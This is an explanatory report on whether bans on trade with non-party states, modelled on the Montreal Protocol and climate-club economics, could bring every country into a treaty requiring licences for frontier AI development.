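# Trade bans on non-parties as a way to bring every state into an AI licensing treaty

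## What is a ban on trade with non-parties, and what would it push states to accept?

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have states conclude a treaty and then license, each on its own territory, the development of the most capable systems, usually called frontier AI. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, which are called its parties. Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out this rule, which applies as custom even to countries that never ratified the convention, such as the United States. A licensing treaty therefore would not stop a state that has not consented to it, called a non-party, from permitting on its territory what the parties forbid on theirs.

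A single state outside an AI treaty can seriously weaken it. A developer that fails to get a licence at home could move abroad, and a government outside the treaty could offer lax rules to attract it. A model trained there could then be used elsewhere, because anyone who holds its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can copy them exactly, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a design for a licensing regime by authors from universities, think tanks and Microsoft, adds that governments may weaken their own rules if they think this will give their firms an edge. A holdout is a non-party whose absence weakens the treaty in these ways and which the parties want to bring in. Many non-parties would not be holdouts, because they have no developers or large data centres,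 though that could change as soon as someone builds there.

Under international law, one general way to bind states without their consent is a decision of the United Nations Security Council, which can apply to every UN member. But the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, each hold a veto, so the council could not impose licensing on either country against its will.

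The remaining option is to change what a state gains and loses by staying out of the treaty. A ban on trade with non-parties does this through a treaty rule that forbids parties to trade certain goods or services with states that haven't joined. For AI, the ban could cover advanced AI chips (the processors that train and run models), the equipment that makes those chips, and access to the models themselves. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the Chemical Weapons Convention both contain such bans.

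### What a licensing duty would involve

A licensing duty requires a state to forbid frontier AI development on its territory unless its own regulator has approved it. Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that a state would have to run, one each for models, firms and data centres. The licences would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, which makes the duty easier for a government to accept but leaves a gap in it.

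The model licence would apply to any system whose training uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the standard count of the calculations in a training run. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example. Before training began, the developer would send the regulator a description of the training procedure, the data and the hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would then assess what risks the system could pose, and the regulator would need the technical means to check that the run took place on the declared hardware. After release, the regulator would also police access to the model, including who may modify or export it and whether its weights are safe from copying. This is probably the most expensive of the licences for a state to run. It requires staff who can judge evaluations of novel systems, and Trager and colleagues observe that the expertise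 for setting standards sits largely in a small number of private organisations, so a regulator would be hiring from the firms it regulates or competing with them for staff.

The firm licence would cover companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. To hold one, a company would have to follow guidance on sharing models, document its past compliance and show that its systems are secure. Each country has few such companies, so the state would mainly have to pay for periodic security audits and face the political consequences of withdrawing a licence from a national champion.

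Operators above a certain size, for instance 1,000 data-centre-grade chips, would need the data-centre licence. They would have to account for every such chip they buy, protect the models they host against theft, and report customers who train frontier models. They could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm or for an unlicensed project. Operators would do most of the record-keeping, and the state would pay for inspectors to check the records, possibly at many sites.

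The example thresholds for models and data centres match only roughly. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of full speed, a plausible rate for real training. A centre with 500 chips would take two months at the slower rate and would fall below the licensing line for data centres, so the training run would still require a licence but no operator would have to report it. Trager and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, in which a developer splits a run across several small clusters, and suggest that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast the links between them are. They also expect the FLOP threshold to need adjusting as algorithms improve. To keep covering the same capabilities, the threshold would have to fall, and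 each reduction would require more firms in more countries to get licences.

Trager and colleagues describe what a licensing system would cost a state but give no figures. A state would pay to build a technical monitoring agency, to keep it current as standards change, and to maintain its cybersecurity throughout. They consider this feasible for the United States or China but infeasible for many smaller or poorer states. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would, at a state's request, monitor firms on its behalf and leave the state to impose the penalties. With that help, a country that hosts no developers and no large data centres would have little to administer. A country that does host them, or hopes to, would likely give up more by letting a regulator stop projects its government wanted than by funding the agency.

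Members would also have to let the IAIO examine their laws and their capacity to enforce them, since in this design it certifies states, not companies. Trager and colleagues leave the inspection of firms to each country's own regulator because governments with leading developers worry that foreign inspectors might take technical secrets. Certification could also require members to write the trade ban into domestic law. A state that joined to recover its supply of chips would then have to apply the ban to states still outside, including neighbours and allies.

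### The two purposes of the ban

One purpose of a trade ban on non-parties is to stop leakage, the movement of a restricted activity or good to places the treaty does not reach. If non-parties cannot buy advanced chips, a developer has less to gain by moving to one. The other purpose is to make staying out damaging enough that states join. Trager and colleagues want both. They expect export restrictions to keep advanced capabilities and inputs away from states that do not comply, and the threat of losing access to AI markets to give every state a reason to sign up. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, emphasizes the second purpose. It argues that members' trade policies would bring others in, even if the regime began with only a few major players.

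A ban can stop leakage without persuading any state to join the treaty. A state with a small economy, no AI industry and little demand for advanced chips loses almost nothing under a ban that keeps frontier developers from setting up there, so its government has no reason to join. A rival power that sees AI as a matter of national survival may decide to build its own chip industry and never depend on the parties again, even if the ban slows its developers for years. A ban can also persuade a state to join without stopping leakage. Smugglers might keep a determined laboratory supplied, while the government of the same state joins because its banks, universities and hospitals want chips they can buy openly.

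The two purposes also call for different bans. To stop leakage, parties need to withhold only what frontier development requires. To put pressure on a holdout state, they need to withhold things that many people there would miss, and their own exporters lose some customers with every addition to the list. Trager and colleagues would add an import ban, under which members refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. This would hurt a state that hopes to sell AI products, whereas an export ban hurts one that needs to buy chips.

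Trade pressure gives a state a reason to join only if joining ends the pressure, and the 2023 design is weak on this point. Trager and colleagues describe certification as necessary for receiving AI exports but probably not sufficient, because governments that restrict chip sales today also weigh other factors. A state could accept the licences, pass the audit and impose the ban on its neighbours, and the United States could still refuse to sell to it. A government that foresaw this would see less value in joining, and a geopolitical rival might see almost none.

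Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of treaties' effects by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as general evidence for the ban. The study found that agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their objectives. The finding is only loosely relevant to whether a ban would persuade holdouts to join, because a treaty can achieve its objectives among its members without gaining new ones.

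### How it differs from sanctions and export controls

Parties to a treaty sanction another party for breaking an obligation it accepted. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, can refer a violation of its safeguards to the Security Council, a route that Trager and colleagues describe as contentious and slow. A ban on trade with non-parties applies automatically to states that have broken no promise, so no one has to establish wrongdoing. The IAIO design deliberately treats the two cases alike, since a state that never joined and a member that stopped enforcing its rules would both lack a certificate and lose the same trade.

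National export controls also differ in that one government can impose and reverse them alone. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of US export restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions eighteen days later, and access resumed on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* No member could impose and lift its part of a treaty ban like this without breaching the treaty. The target of an export control also usually has no treaty it can join to end the control.

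The current US restrictions on China show what that means in practice. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few of the H200 chips they may still buy under licence because they were trying to build their own supply. He added that they were probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the controls are both holding China back and encouraging it to do without American chips. They don't test whether a ban can win members, because the United States was not offering membership of anything.

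Groups of exporting countries that coordinate their controls, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, are a middle option between national controls and a treaty ban. Members share information about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut one another, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot buy from another. Trager and colleagues propose borrowing the rule against undercutting. Such a group alone stops leakage but does not offer buyers a bargain.

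### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty requires licensing of frontier AI, and the United States, whose participation would matter most, opposes the idea. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

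The most active channel is between the United States and China. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a way to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two governments to share practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. When the leaders met in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. They promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, while China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures against the new chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. None of these understandings obliges either government to license AI developers.

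Domestic law goes further, though mostly in bills. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and assess serious risks, but it does not require approval before training. In the United States, the bill that comes closest to requiring a licence is the Ban Superintelligence Act. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue permits for "advanced" AI work, set and adjust the threshold itself, and have full access to laboratories' data centres. The worst offenders could face twenty years in prison.

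Rival American proposals would let the government block AI models instead of requiring its approval first. They include the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives and a Senate draft that Stan (2026) covers in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic's own draft is narrower still: a federal judge could halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A licence requires the developer to make its case before it starts, whereas a blocking power requires the government to notice the danger in time and make the case itself. None of these bills is law, and with Democrats about to control Congress and a Republican in the White House, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.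 The firm thinks Congress may restrict AI chip exports before the new members take their seats.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to negotiate with every state from the start. On 21 November, the states meeting in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord for two more years, without committing to binding rules. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that the talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Under a treaty with a non-party ban, a few willing states would sign first, and the loss of trade with them would press the rest to join. How much those few could withhold depends on who they are. A founding group without the United States would lack the country whose companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips.

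## How can the loss of trade change a state's decision to stay outside a treaty?

A ban on trade with non-parties can bring a state into the treaty only if it makes staying out worse for the state than joining. Without a ban, a state is usually better off staying out. A treaty that makes AI development safer benefits every state, including those that never signed, but only members pay for regulators and give up projects they wanted. Economists call a state that benefits without sharing these burdens a free rider.

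### The free-rider game

Suppose there are ten identical states. Each state that licenses frontier AI pays $4 billion a year to do so, and its restraint gives every state, itself included, $1 billion a year in added safety. If all ten join the treaty, each gets $10 billion of safety for $4 billion, a net gain of $6 billion. A state that leaves while the other nine stay gets $9 billion of safety and pays nothing, so it is $3 billion better off outside. The gap is the same however many others join, because a state that leaves always saves $4 billion and gives up only the $1 billion of safety it got from its own restraint. If every government reasons this way, none joins and each misses out on the $6 billion gain. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

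In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett argues that because joining an environmental treaty is voluntary, the treaty's own terms have to make joining worthwhile. He also warns that full membership can hide free riding. If a treaty asks for very little, every state can sign it and still do too little. An AI treaty could get every state to sign in this way by setting its licensing threshold above any model that anyone plans to train.

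AI differs from pollution in ways that could weaken or strengthen a state's incentive to stay outside a treaty. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but the danger from AI may depend mostly on the least careful developer. The last state outside a treaty would then gain a lot of safety from its own restraint, perhaps enough to join without a trade ban. But a government that expects to pull ahead while its rivals hold back would give up that lead by joining, and the loss could matter far more to it than the expense of running a regulator.

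Formal models of AI agreements have focused on this race. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), two states or blocs either keep to an agreement or develop AI as fast as they can, at greater risk. The agreement is most stable if defecting first adds little to a side's chance of winning and if the agreement greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a voluntary pause that countries can secretly break. Cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheating country could catch up with the frozen frontier. In one worked example, cooperation lasts only until month 18.9.

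No formal model of an AI agreement from 2025 or 2026 seems to include exclusion from trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest, but it contains no game-theoretic model. It outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The theory of how such a ban might change a state's decision therefore comes from environmental economics.

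If members punish a state for staying outside the treaty by dropping their own licensing rules, they bring back the danger they joined to avoid. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this an internal punishment because it uses only the choices available in the original game. Barrett argues that when three or more states can renegotiate, internal punishments may be unable to sustain full cooperation, which is a reason to be cautious about two-player models. Trade gives members an external punishment, because they can withhold something the outsider values while keeping their own licensing rules.

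### The tipping point

Once members refuse to trade with outsiders, whether a state should join depends on which states have already joined. Barrett observes that membership then resembles a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what most others do. A single member has little trade to withhold, so its ban does little harm. But when most of the world's suppliers belong, an outsider has few places left to buy. The tipping point is the level of membership above which a state loses more by staying out than by joining.

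A simplified inequality can show where that point lies. A state joins when

s(1 − r)V > C

Here V is what the restricted goods are worth to the state each year, and s is the share of world supply that the parties hold. The ban cuts the state off from goods worth sV. The state can replace a share r of them by buying from other non-parties, making its own or smuggling. C is the yearly cost of the licensing duty minus the value of the safety the state gains from its own restraint, so it corresponds to the $3 billion gap in the ten-state game.

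Suppose V is $10 billion and C is $3 billion. All numbers in this example are hypothetical. The table shows the state's yearly loss from staying out, in billions of dollars.

| Share of supply held by parties (s) | Loss if it can replace 40% (r = 0.4) | Loss if it can replace 75% (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

With r at 0.4, the state joins once s passes 0.5. With r at 0.75, it loses at most $2.5 billion even if every supplier in the world belongs to the treaty, which is not enough to make it join. The same is true of any r above 0.7 in this example. A later section considers what r might be for AI chips, which matters more than any other number here.

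Because s grows as suppliers join, one accession can cause another. If the parties hold 55% of supply, a state with r at 0.4 joins, since its tipping point is 50%. If that state brings 15% of world supply, the parties then hold 70%, which is enough to bring in a state with r at 0.55, whose tipping point is about 67%. If the first state had been only a buyer, the parties' share would have stayed at 55% and the second state would have stayed out. So under an export ban, new members that make no chips or chip-making equipment add no pressure on the holdouts, however many join. They would add pressure if the treaty also banned imports from non-parties, because each new member would close another market to the holdouts.

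The inequality treats a state as one buyer, but the losses fall on particular firms and institutions, which have to persuade their government to join. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, which covers 647 environmental treaties, argues that trade provisions lead businesses in non-party states to press for membership. It finds that treaties restricting economic activity tend to have more amendments and attract more new parties. This is a correlation, and it may arise because states write trade restrictions into treaties they already expect others to join.

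Two changes to the example matter for AI. If a state thinks joining has only an even chance of restoring its supply, its expected gain from joining is halved. Even with every supplier inside the treaty, a state with r at 0.4 would then gain $3 billion, which is no more than the cost of joining. Help with the cost of licensing makes joining more attractive. If the parties paid $1 billion of it, C would fall to $2 billion, and a state with r at 0.75 would join once s passed 0.8.

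Barrett thinks the ozone treaty needed such payments for fairness as well. A threat of sanctions can force a country to pay to solve a problem it has little interest in solving, and he considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders. But he argues that payments alone do almost nothing to make an agreement enforceable.

### Why the ban should wait for enough members

If all states are identical, the game has two stable outcomes, in which either no state joins or every state does. A treaty that starts with few members could fail to attract more. Until membership reached the tipping point, the first members would pay for licensing and lose sales, while outsiders would feel little pressure to join. Each government would foresee this and prefer to wait for the others.

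A minimum participation clause delays the treaty's obligations, or the ban, until enough states have ratified. A government can then ratify without risking being left among a few members bearing the costs. Once the threshold is met, the remaining states face a ban that already hurts. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty has such a clause to coordinate governments. In his model, every state joins and the parties never restrict trade.

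A clause that brings a treaty into force only after enough states ratify it does little without a ban on trade with non-parties. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had such a clause, yet this did little to change behaviour. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if the other industrialised countries did the same, but they refused and it dropped the tax. A conditional promise like this protects the state making it but gives the others no reason to follow.

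*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz, 2024) describes the same feedback in a treaty on pollution from ships, under which ports admit only ships that meet its technical standards. As more countries join, ships that fail the standards can use fewer ports. The paper reports that ships meeting the standards now carry over 99% of the world's oil. The comparison with AI is imperfect because any country with a port adds pressure by joining the shipping treaty, whereas only a few countries could add much pressure to a ban on chip exports.

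An AI treaty should therefore probably set its threshold by share of supply, not by number of states. In the first example, a ban that started at 40% of supply would begin too early to get the state with r at 0.4 to join. A threshold of 90% would be high enough, but any supplier with more than a tenth of the market could then block the ban by staying out, and could demand weaker licensing rules in return for joining.

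Trager and colleagues would also apply the ban to members that break the rules. According to Barrett's 1999 article, this adds little difficulty. A member can gain no more by cheating than by behaving like a non-party, so a punishment large enough to deter staying out also deters cheating. For AI, this assumes that the other parties can detect an unlicensed training run.

### Nordhaus's climate clubs

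Nordhaus's 2015 study is the best-known attempt to quantify the idea. He divided the world into 15 regions and gave each a choice between joining a "climate club" and staying out. Members had to keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, and they charged a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus combined four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, he searched for a stable membership, in which no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

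In Nordhaus's simulations, no region joined at any target carbon price without a tariff. At $12.50 and $25 per ton, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of at least 5% secured more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. Six of the 44 combinations of price and tariff had no stable membership. Nordhaus also ran simulations that started with the countries that had binding targets under Kyoto, without penalties for leaving, and the group collapsed every time.

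In his example, all other high-income countries belong to a club with a $25 carbon price. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club without a tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with a 4% tariff.

The failure at $100 matters most for AI. The cost of cutting emissions, C, rises steeply with the target, but the harm from a tariff, V, stays the same, so at some point regions prefer to pay the tariff. A mild ban might be enough for a treaty that required cheap safety tests, but any ban might fail if the treaty stopped a government from building the systems it most wanted. *Trade sanctions and green trade liberalization*, which models the loss of trade privileges for countries that break environmental standards, similarly finds that the threat secures compliance if the standards are not too strict.

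Nordhaus assumed that non-members would not retaliate, because he expected countries to change trade law to forbid it. The later paper *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* tests this assumption and finds that sanctions can enlarge a coalition that is already large, but that retaliation can break up a small one. This is a serious problem for an AI treaty that begins with a few states, because holdouts would have the most reason to retaliate when the treaty was weakest.

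A trade ban also hurts a state less when more states are willing to keep trading with it. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models the sanctions on Russia and treats India and China together as a large bystander. In the version that best fits the data, the bystander sides with Russia, which halves Russia's loss. In the example above, halving the loss would keep the state with r at 0.4 out of the treaty, since its greatest possible loss would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion. *Bystander on the Fence* argues that the sanctioning countries could have hurt Russia more by making the bystander a better offer, which suggests that an AI treaty should recruit a holdout's likely alternative suppliers first.

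### Would the parties carry out the threat?

Members want to impose Nordhaus's tariffs because they can gain from them, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. A large importer that charges a small tariff can push down the price it pays foreign sellers and so gain overall. In the American example, the United States gains $36.7 billion from trade effects as a member, mostly at the expense of the regions still outside.

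In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. In Barrett's account, the United States could believe the threat because carrying it out would have hurt no one else. The Kyoto Protocol allowed its members to bar a country that broke the rules from selling emission permits. Barrett doubts they would have done this to a large seller, because it would have raised the price of permits for every country that needed to buy them.

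The main objection to a ban on AI chips is that if it harmed the parties more than it benefited them, a holdout could expect them to give up and would have no reason to join. Making the ban harsher doesn't solve the problem, because Barrett finds that threats generally become less credible as they become more severe. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), a model of climate coalitions, estimates that when members bear half of the losses they impose on outsiders, sanctions do less to enlarge the coalition and emissions rise.

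Barrett argues that a trade ban can leave the states that impose it better off if it stops leakage. Parties to the Montreal Protocol had reason to refuse trade with non-parties, because otherwise the production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have moved to those countries and undone the parties' cuts. The threat of a ban was credible because the parties would have wanted one even if it persuaded no state to join. Parties to an AI treaty would be in a similar position if selling chips to a non-party allowed unlicensed frontier development to move there. They would impose the ban willingly if the lost sales harmed them less than the leakage would have.

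Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted leakage to a holdout would do the parties $5 billion of harm a year, and that refusing to sell to it would lose them $2 billion a year in profits. If the holdout can replace 40% of the banned goods, the ban might prevent 60% of the harm, worth $3 billion, and the parties would gain by imposing it. If the holdout can replace 75%, the ban would prevent only $1.25 billion of harm, which is less than the lost profits. The more of the goods a holdout can replace, the less it loses by staying out and the less reason the parties have to carry out the threat.

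A ban that benefits the parties as a group may still leave some of them worse off. The countries that make chips and chip-making equipment would lose sales, while every party would share the added safety. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled an embargo by treaty members on outsiders. Depending on how much the countries differed, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases a credible threat of embargo would have held a global agreement together, and payments between members could sometimes make the threat credible. Under an AI treaty, other parties might compensate the exporting countries, for example by guaranteeing to buy some of the chips that the holdout would have bought.

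A government whose export controls already bar sales of its best chips to a rival has shown that it will accept the lost sales, so a treaty ban on the same chips would be credible. But the rival has already lost that trade and would lose little more by staying out. The parties could put pressure on it only by promising to restore sales if it joined.

### Making the ban automatic

One reply to the credibility objection is to make the ban automatic, so that governments don't have to decide whether to carry out the threat when doing so hurts. The domestic laws that Trager and colleagues want members to pass could direct officials to refuse an export licence for any restricted chip going to a non-party. A government that wanted to make an exception would then have to change the law, probably against opposition from the treaty's supporters. Under a discretionary ban, it could make an exception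 simply by doing nothing. Exporting firms would also know the rule in advance and could plan their sales around it.

Writing the ban into domestic law makes backing down harder, but the legislature can repeal that law, and a law that lets ministers grant waivers would leave them most of the discretion it was meant to remove. Parties can also renegotiate the treaty, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did several times in its first decade, or withdraw from it. A holdout would consider whether the ban would still serve the exporting countries' interests after several years of lost sales. It could reasonably expect the law to change if the ban no longer served those interests. Otherwise, the law would mainly prevent delay and lobbying by exporters for exemptions.

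An exporter that depended on other parties would have less reason to withdraw. A country whose firms design advanced chips but have them made abroad, on machines from a third country, could lose its supply of chips if it left and the others applied the ban to it. Each of them would have to be willing to cut off a major partner, and they would be least willing if that partner were the largest buyer of what they make.

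## Did the Montreal Protocol's trade bans bring every state in?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer contained a ban on trade with non-parties from the start, and every state eventually joined it. Governments adopted the treaty in September 1987 to limit two groups of chemicals: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam and to clean electronic parts, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Both rise into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of a given chemical does the same damage wherever it escapes, so each government had an incentive to stay outside the treaty and benefit from other countries' cuts.

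The Montreal Protocol's trade ban probably helped to bring in countries that depended on exports, most clearly South Korea. It was not enough for China or India, which did not join until rich countries offered them money. The ban, the money and the substitutes for CFCs all came within a few years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

### What Article 4 forbade

The ban in Article 4 of the protocol began with imports. From 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty came into force, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from any non-party. A country outside the treaty could still make CFCs but could no longer sell them to members.

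The original rule on exports was weaker than the current one. In the 1987 version of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), only developing-country parties had to stop exporting to non-parties, starting in 1993. Rich countries, which made most of the chemicals, faced an accounting penalty instead. The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes and shipped 20 to a non-party. Its consumption would have been 80 tonnes under the old method and 100 under the new one, so every tonne it sold outside the treaty used up part of a shrinking national allowance. According to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, the rule gave exporting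 countries a reason to persuade their customers to join.

At meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, the parties replaced this arrangement with a plain export ban. The amended Protocol, as published by UNEP, requires every party to ban exports to non-parties of the CFCs and halons it originally controlled, starting on 1 January 1993.

Article 4 also covered goods containing the chemicals. The parties listed six categories of these goods, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties then had a year to stop importing those goods from non-parties, unless they had formally objected to the list. They never wrote similar lists for chemicals they added to the treaty later. The OECD explains that those chemicals were due to disappear before an import ban could start, and that the main producers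 had already joined.

The most ambitious clause covered products made with the chemicals but not containing them. In the late 1980s that meant a huge range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The parties did not ban these goods in 1987, but promised to decide within five years of the treaty's entry into force whether a ban was feasible. Their expert panel reported in 1993 that inspectors could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, at great expense, but none in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. The parties accepted the panel's advice not to proceed and asked it to review the question periodically.

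This precedent counts against one part of the plan by Trager and colleagues, under which treaty members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Customs officers could not tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs, and it would be at least as hard for them to tell whether an unlicensed model had helped to design one.

The rules on technology were weaker. Parties only had to "discourage" exports of equipment and know-how for making or using the chemicals, but they did have to stop providing new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives was exempt. A firm could still sell a CFC plant to a non-party without government support. That gap probably did little harm, because CFC production was decades old and many countries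 already knew how to do it. Advanced chip-making equipment comes from very few suppliers, so a similar gap in an AI treaty could do much more harm.

Two further paragraphs determine whom the ban affects. Paragraph 8 lets the parties permit trade with a non-party if their annual meeting finds that the non-party fully complies with the treaty's controls and has submitted data to show this. In 1987 the exception covered only imports from the non-party, but the amended text also covers exports to it. The non-party must also comply with Article 4 itself, so it has to apply the ban to other non-parties. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that a small committee of parties examined the data and judged which non-parties deserved the exemption. Because of this exception, the ban penalises states for what they do rather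 than for failing to sign, which bears on whether the ban is compatible with world trade law. The exception also matters for places that cannot join UN treaties, such as Taiwan.

Paragraph 9, which the parties added later, applies the ban chemical by chemical. A state that joined the protocol but rejected the controls on a particular substance counts as a non-party for that substance, so parties must refuse to trade that substance with it but can still trade the other chemicals. This works because each control measure applies to a specific chemical. An AI treaty that lowered its licensing threshold could not easily copy the rule, because the same chips can be used for training runs above and below any threshold.

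### Who joined, and when

The protocol had a minimum participation clause of the kind Barrett recommends. It could not enter into force until at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it. It met those conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, with about thirty members. According to *An International Climate Success Story*, by the Climate Leadership Council, an American advocacy group, the early members included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan.

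According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting in June 1990. Membership then rose quickly and reached 163 by September 1997. The OECD counted 24 remaining non-parties, with about 120 million people in total. None produced or used much of the controlled chemicals, and most were newly formed states or countries at war. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) gives a membership of 170 in September 1999. When Timor-Leste ratified on 16 September 2009, every state then in existence was a party.

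The last dozen years of this record therefore provide little evidence about the ban's effect, since the remaining states had small markets and often barely functioning governments. Countries with something at stake decided to join between 1987 and the mid-1990s, whether because of the ban or for other reasons.

The later amendments offer a rough additional test, because each one created a new group of non-parties. The London amendments added widely used chemicals, including the solvent methyl chloroform, and from August 1993 parties to the amendments could not trade these chemicals with states that had not accepted them. The Copenhagen amendments at first banned trade in only one group of chemicals, the HBFCs, which had no identified use, so a state that ignored Copenhagen lost practically no trade in the early years. About seven years after each set was adopted, 116 states had accepted London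 and 99 had accepted Copenhagen.

The ban may explain the higher figure for London, but the London amendments also set up a fund to pay developing countries, which gave those countries a strong reason to accept them regardless of trade. States that joined the protocol late also took on any amendment already in force, as DeSombre points out, so some of these acceptances were not separate decisions.

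### South Korea, China and India

The OECD calls South Korea, which joined in 1992, perhaps the most important example of a country that the ban induced to join. Losing imported CFCs should not have worried it much, because its own production rose from 36% of consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Its exports were more exposed, since its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989 and went mainly to the United States and Europe.

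Electronics were not among the six listed product categories. They came under the clause on goods made with CFCs, and the parties dropped the idea of banning those goods in 1993, a year after South Korea joined. So if fear for its electronics industry led South Korea to join, it was responding to a ban that never took effect and that the parties' own experts thought unworkable. The government could not have known this in 1992. A threat can work while it remains uncertain, but a holdout that studied this history would have less reason to fear a similar clause in an AI treaty.

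Financial aid is a poor explanation for South Korea's decision to join. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were much higher than the aid it could expect, and it later agreed to a request not to draw on the fund. South Korea also had reasons to join besides the trade ban, since multinational companies had made clear that they were abandoning CFCs, and a country that wanted to sell advanced electronics would soon have had to switch anyway. The OECD's case that the ban influenced the decision is based on what South Korea stood to lose, without evidence from inside its government, so it is suggestive but not proof.

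The same threat of trade bans did not persuade China or India to join. Together they had nearly 40% of the world's population and used few CFCs, but their use would grow quickly as families bought refrigerators. Each could have supplied its own large home market, and both made clear that they would join only in return for adequate financial help.

The parties agreed at London to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of following the treaty. They set its budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million to cover the accession of China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties then provided $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

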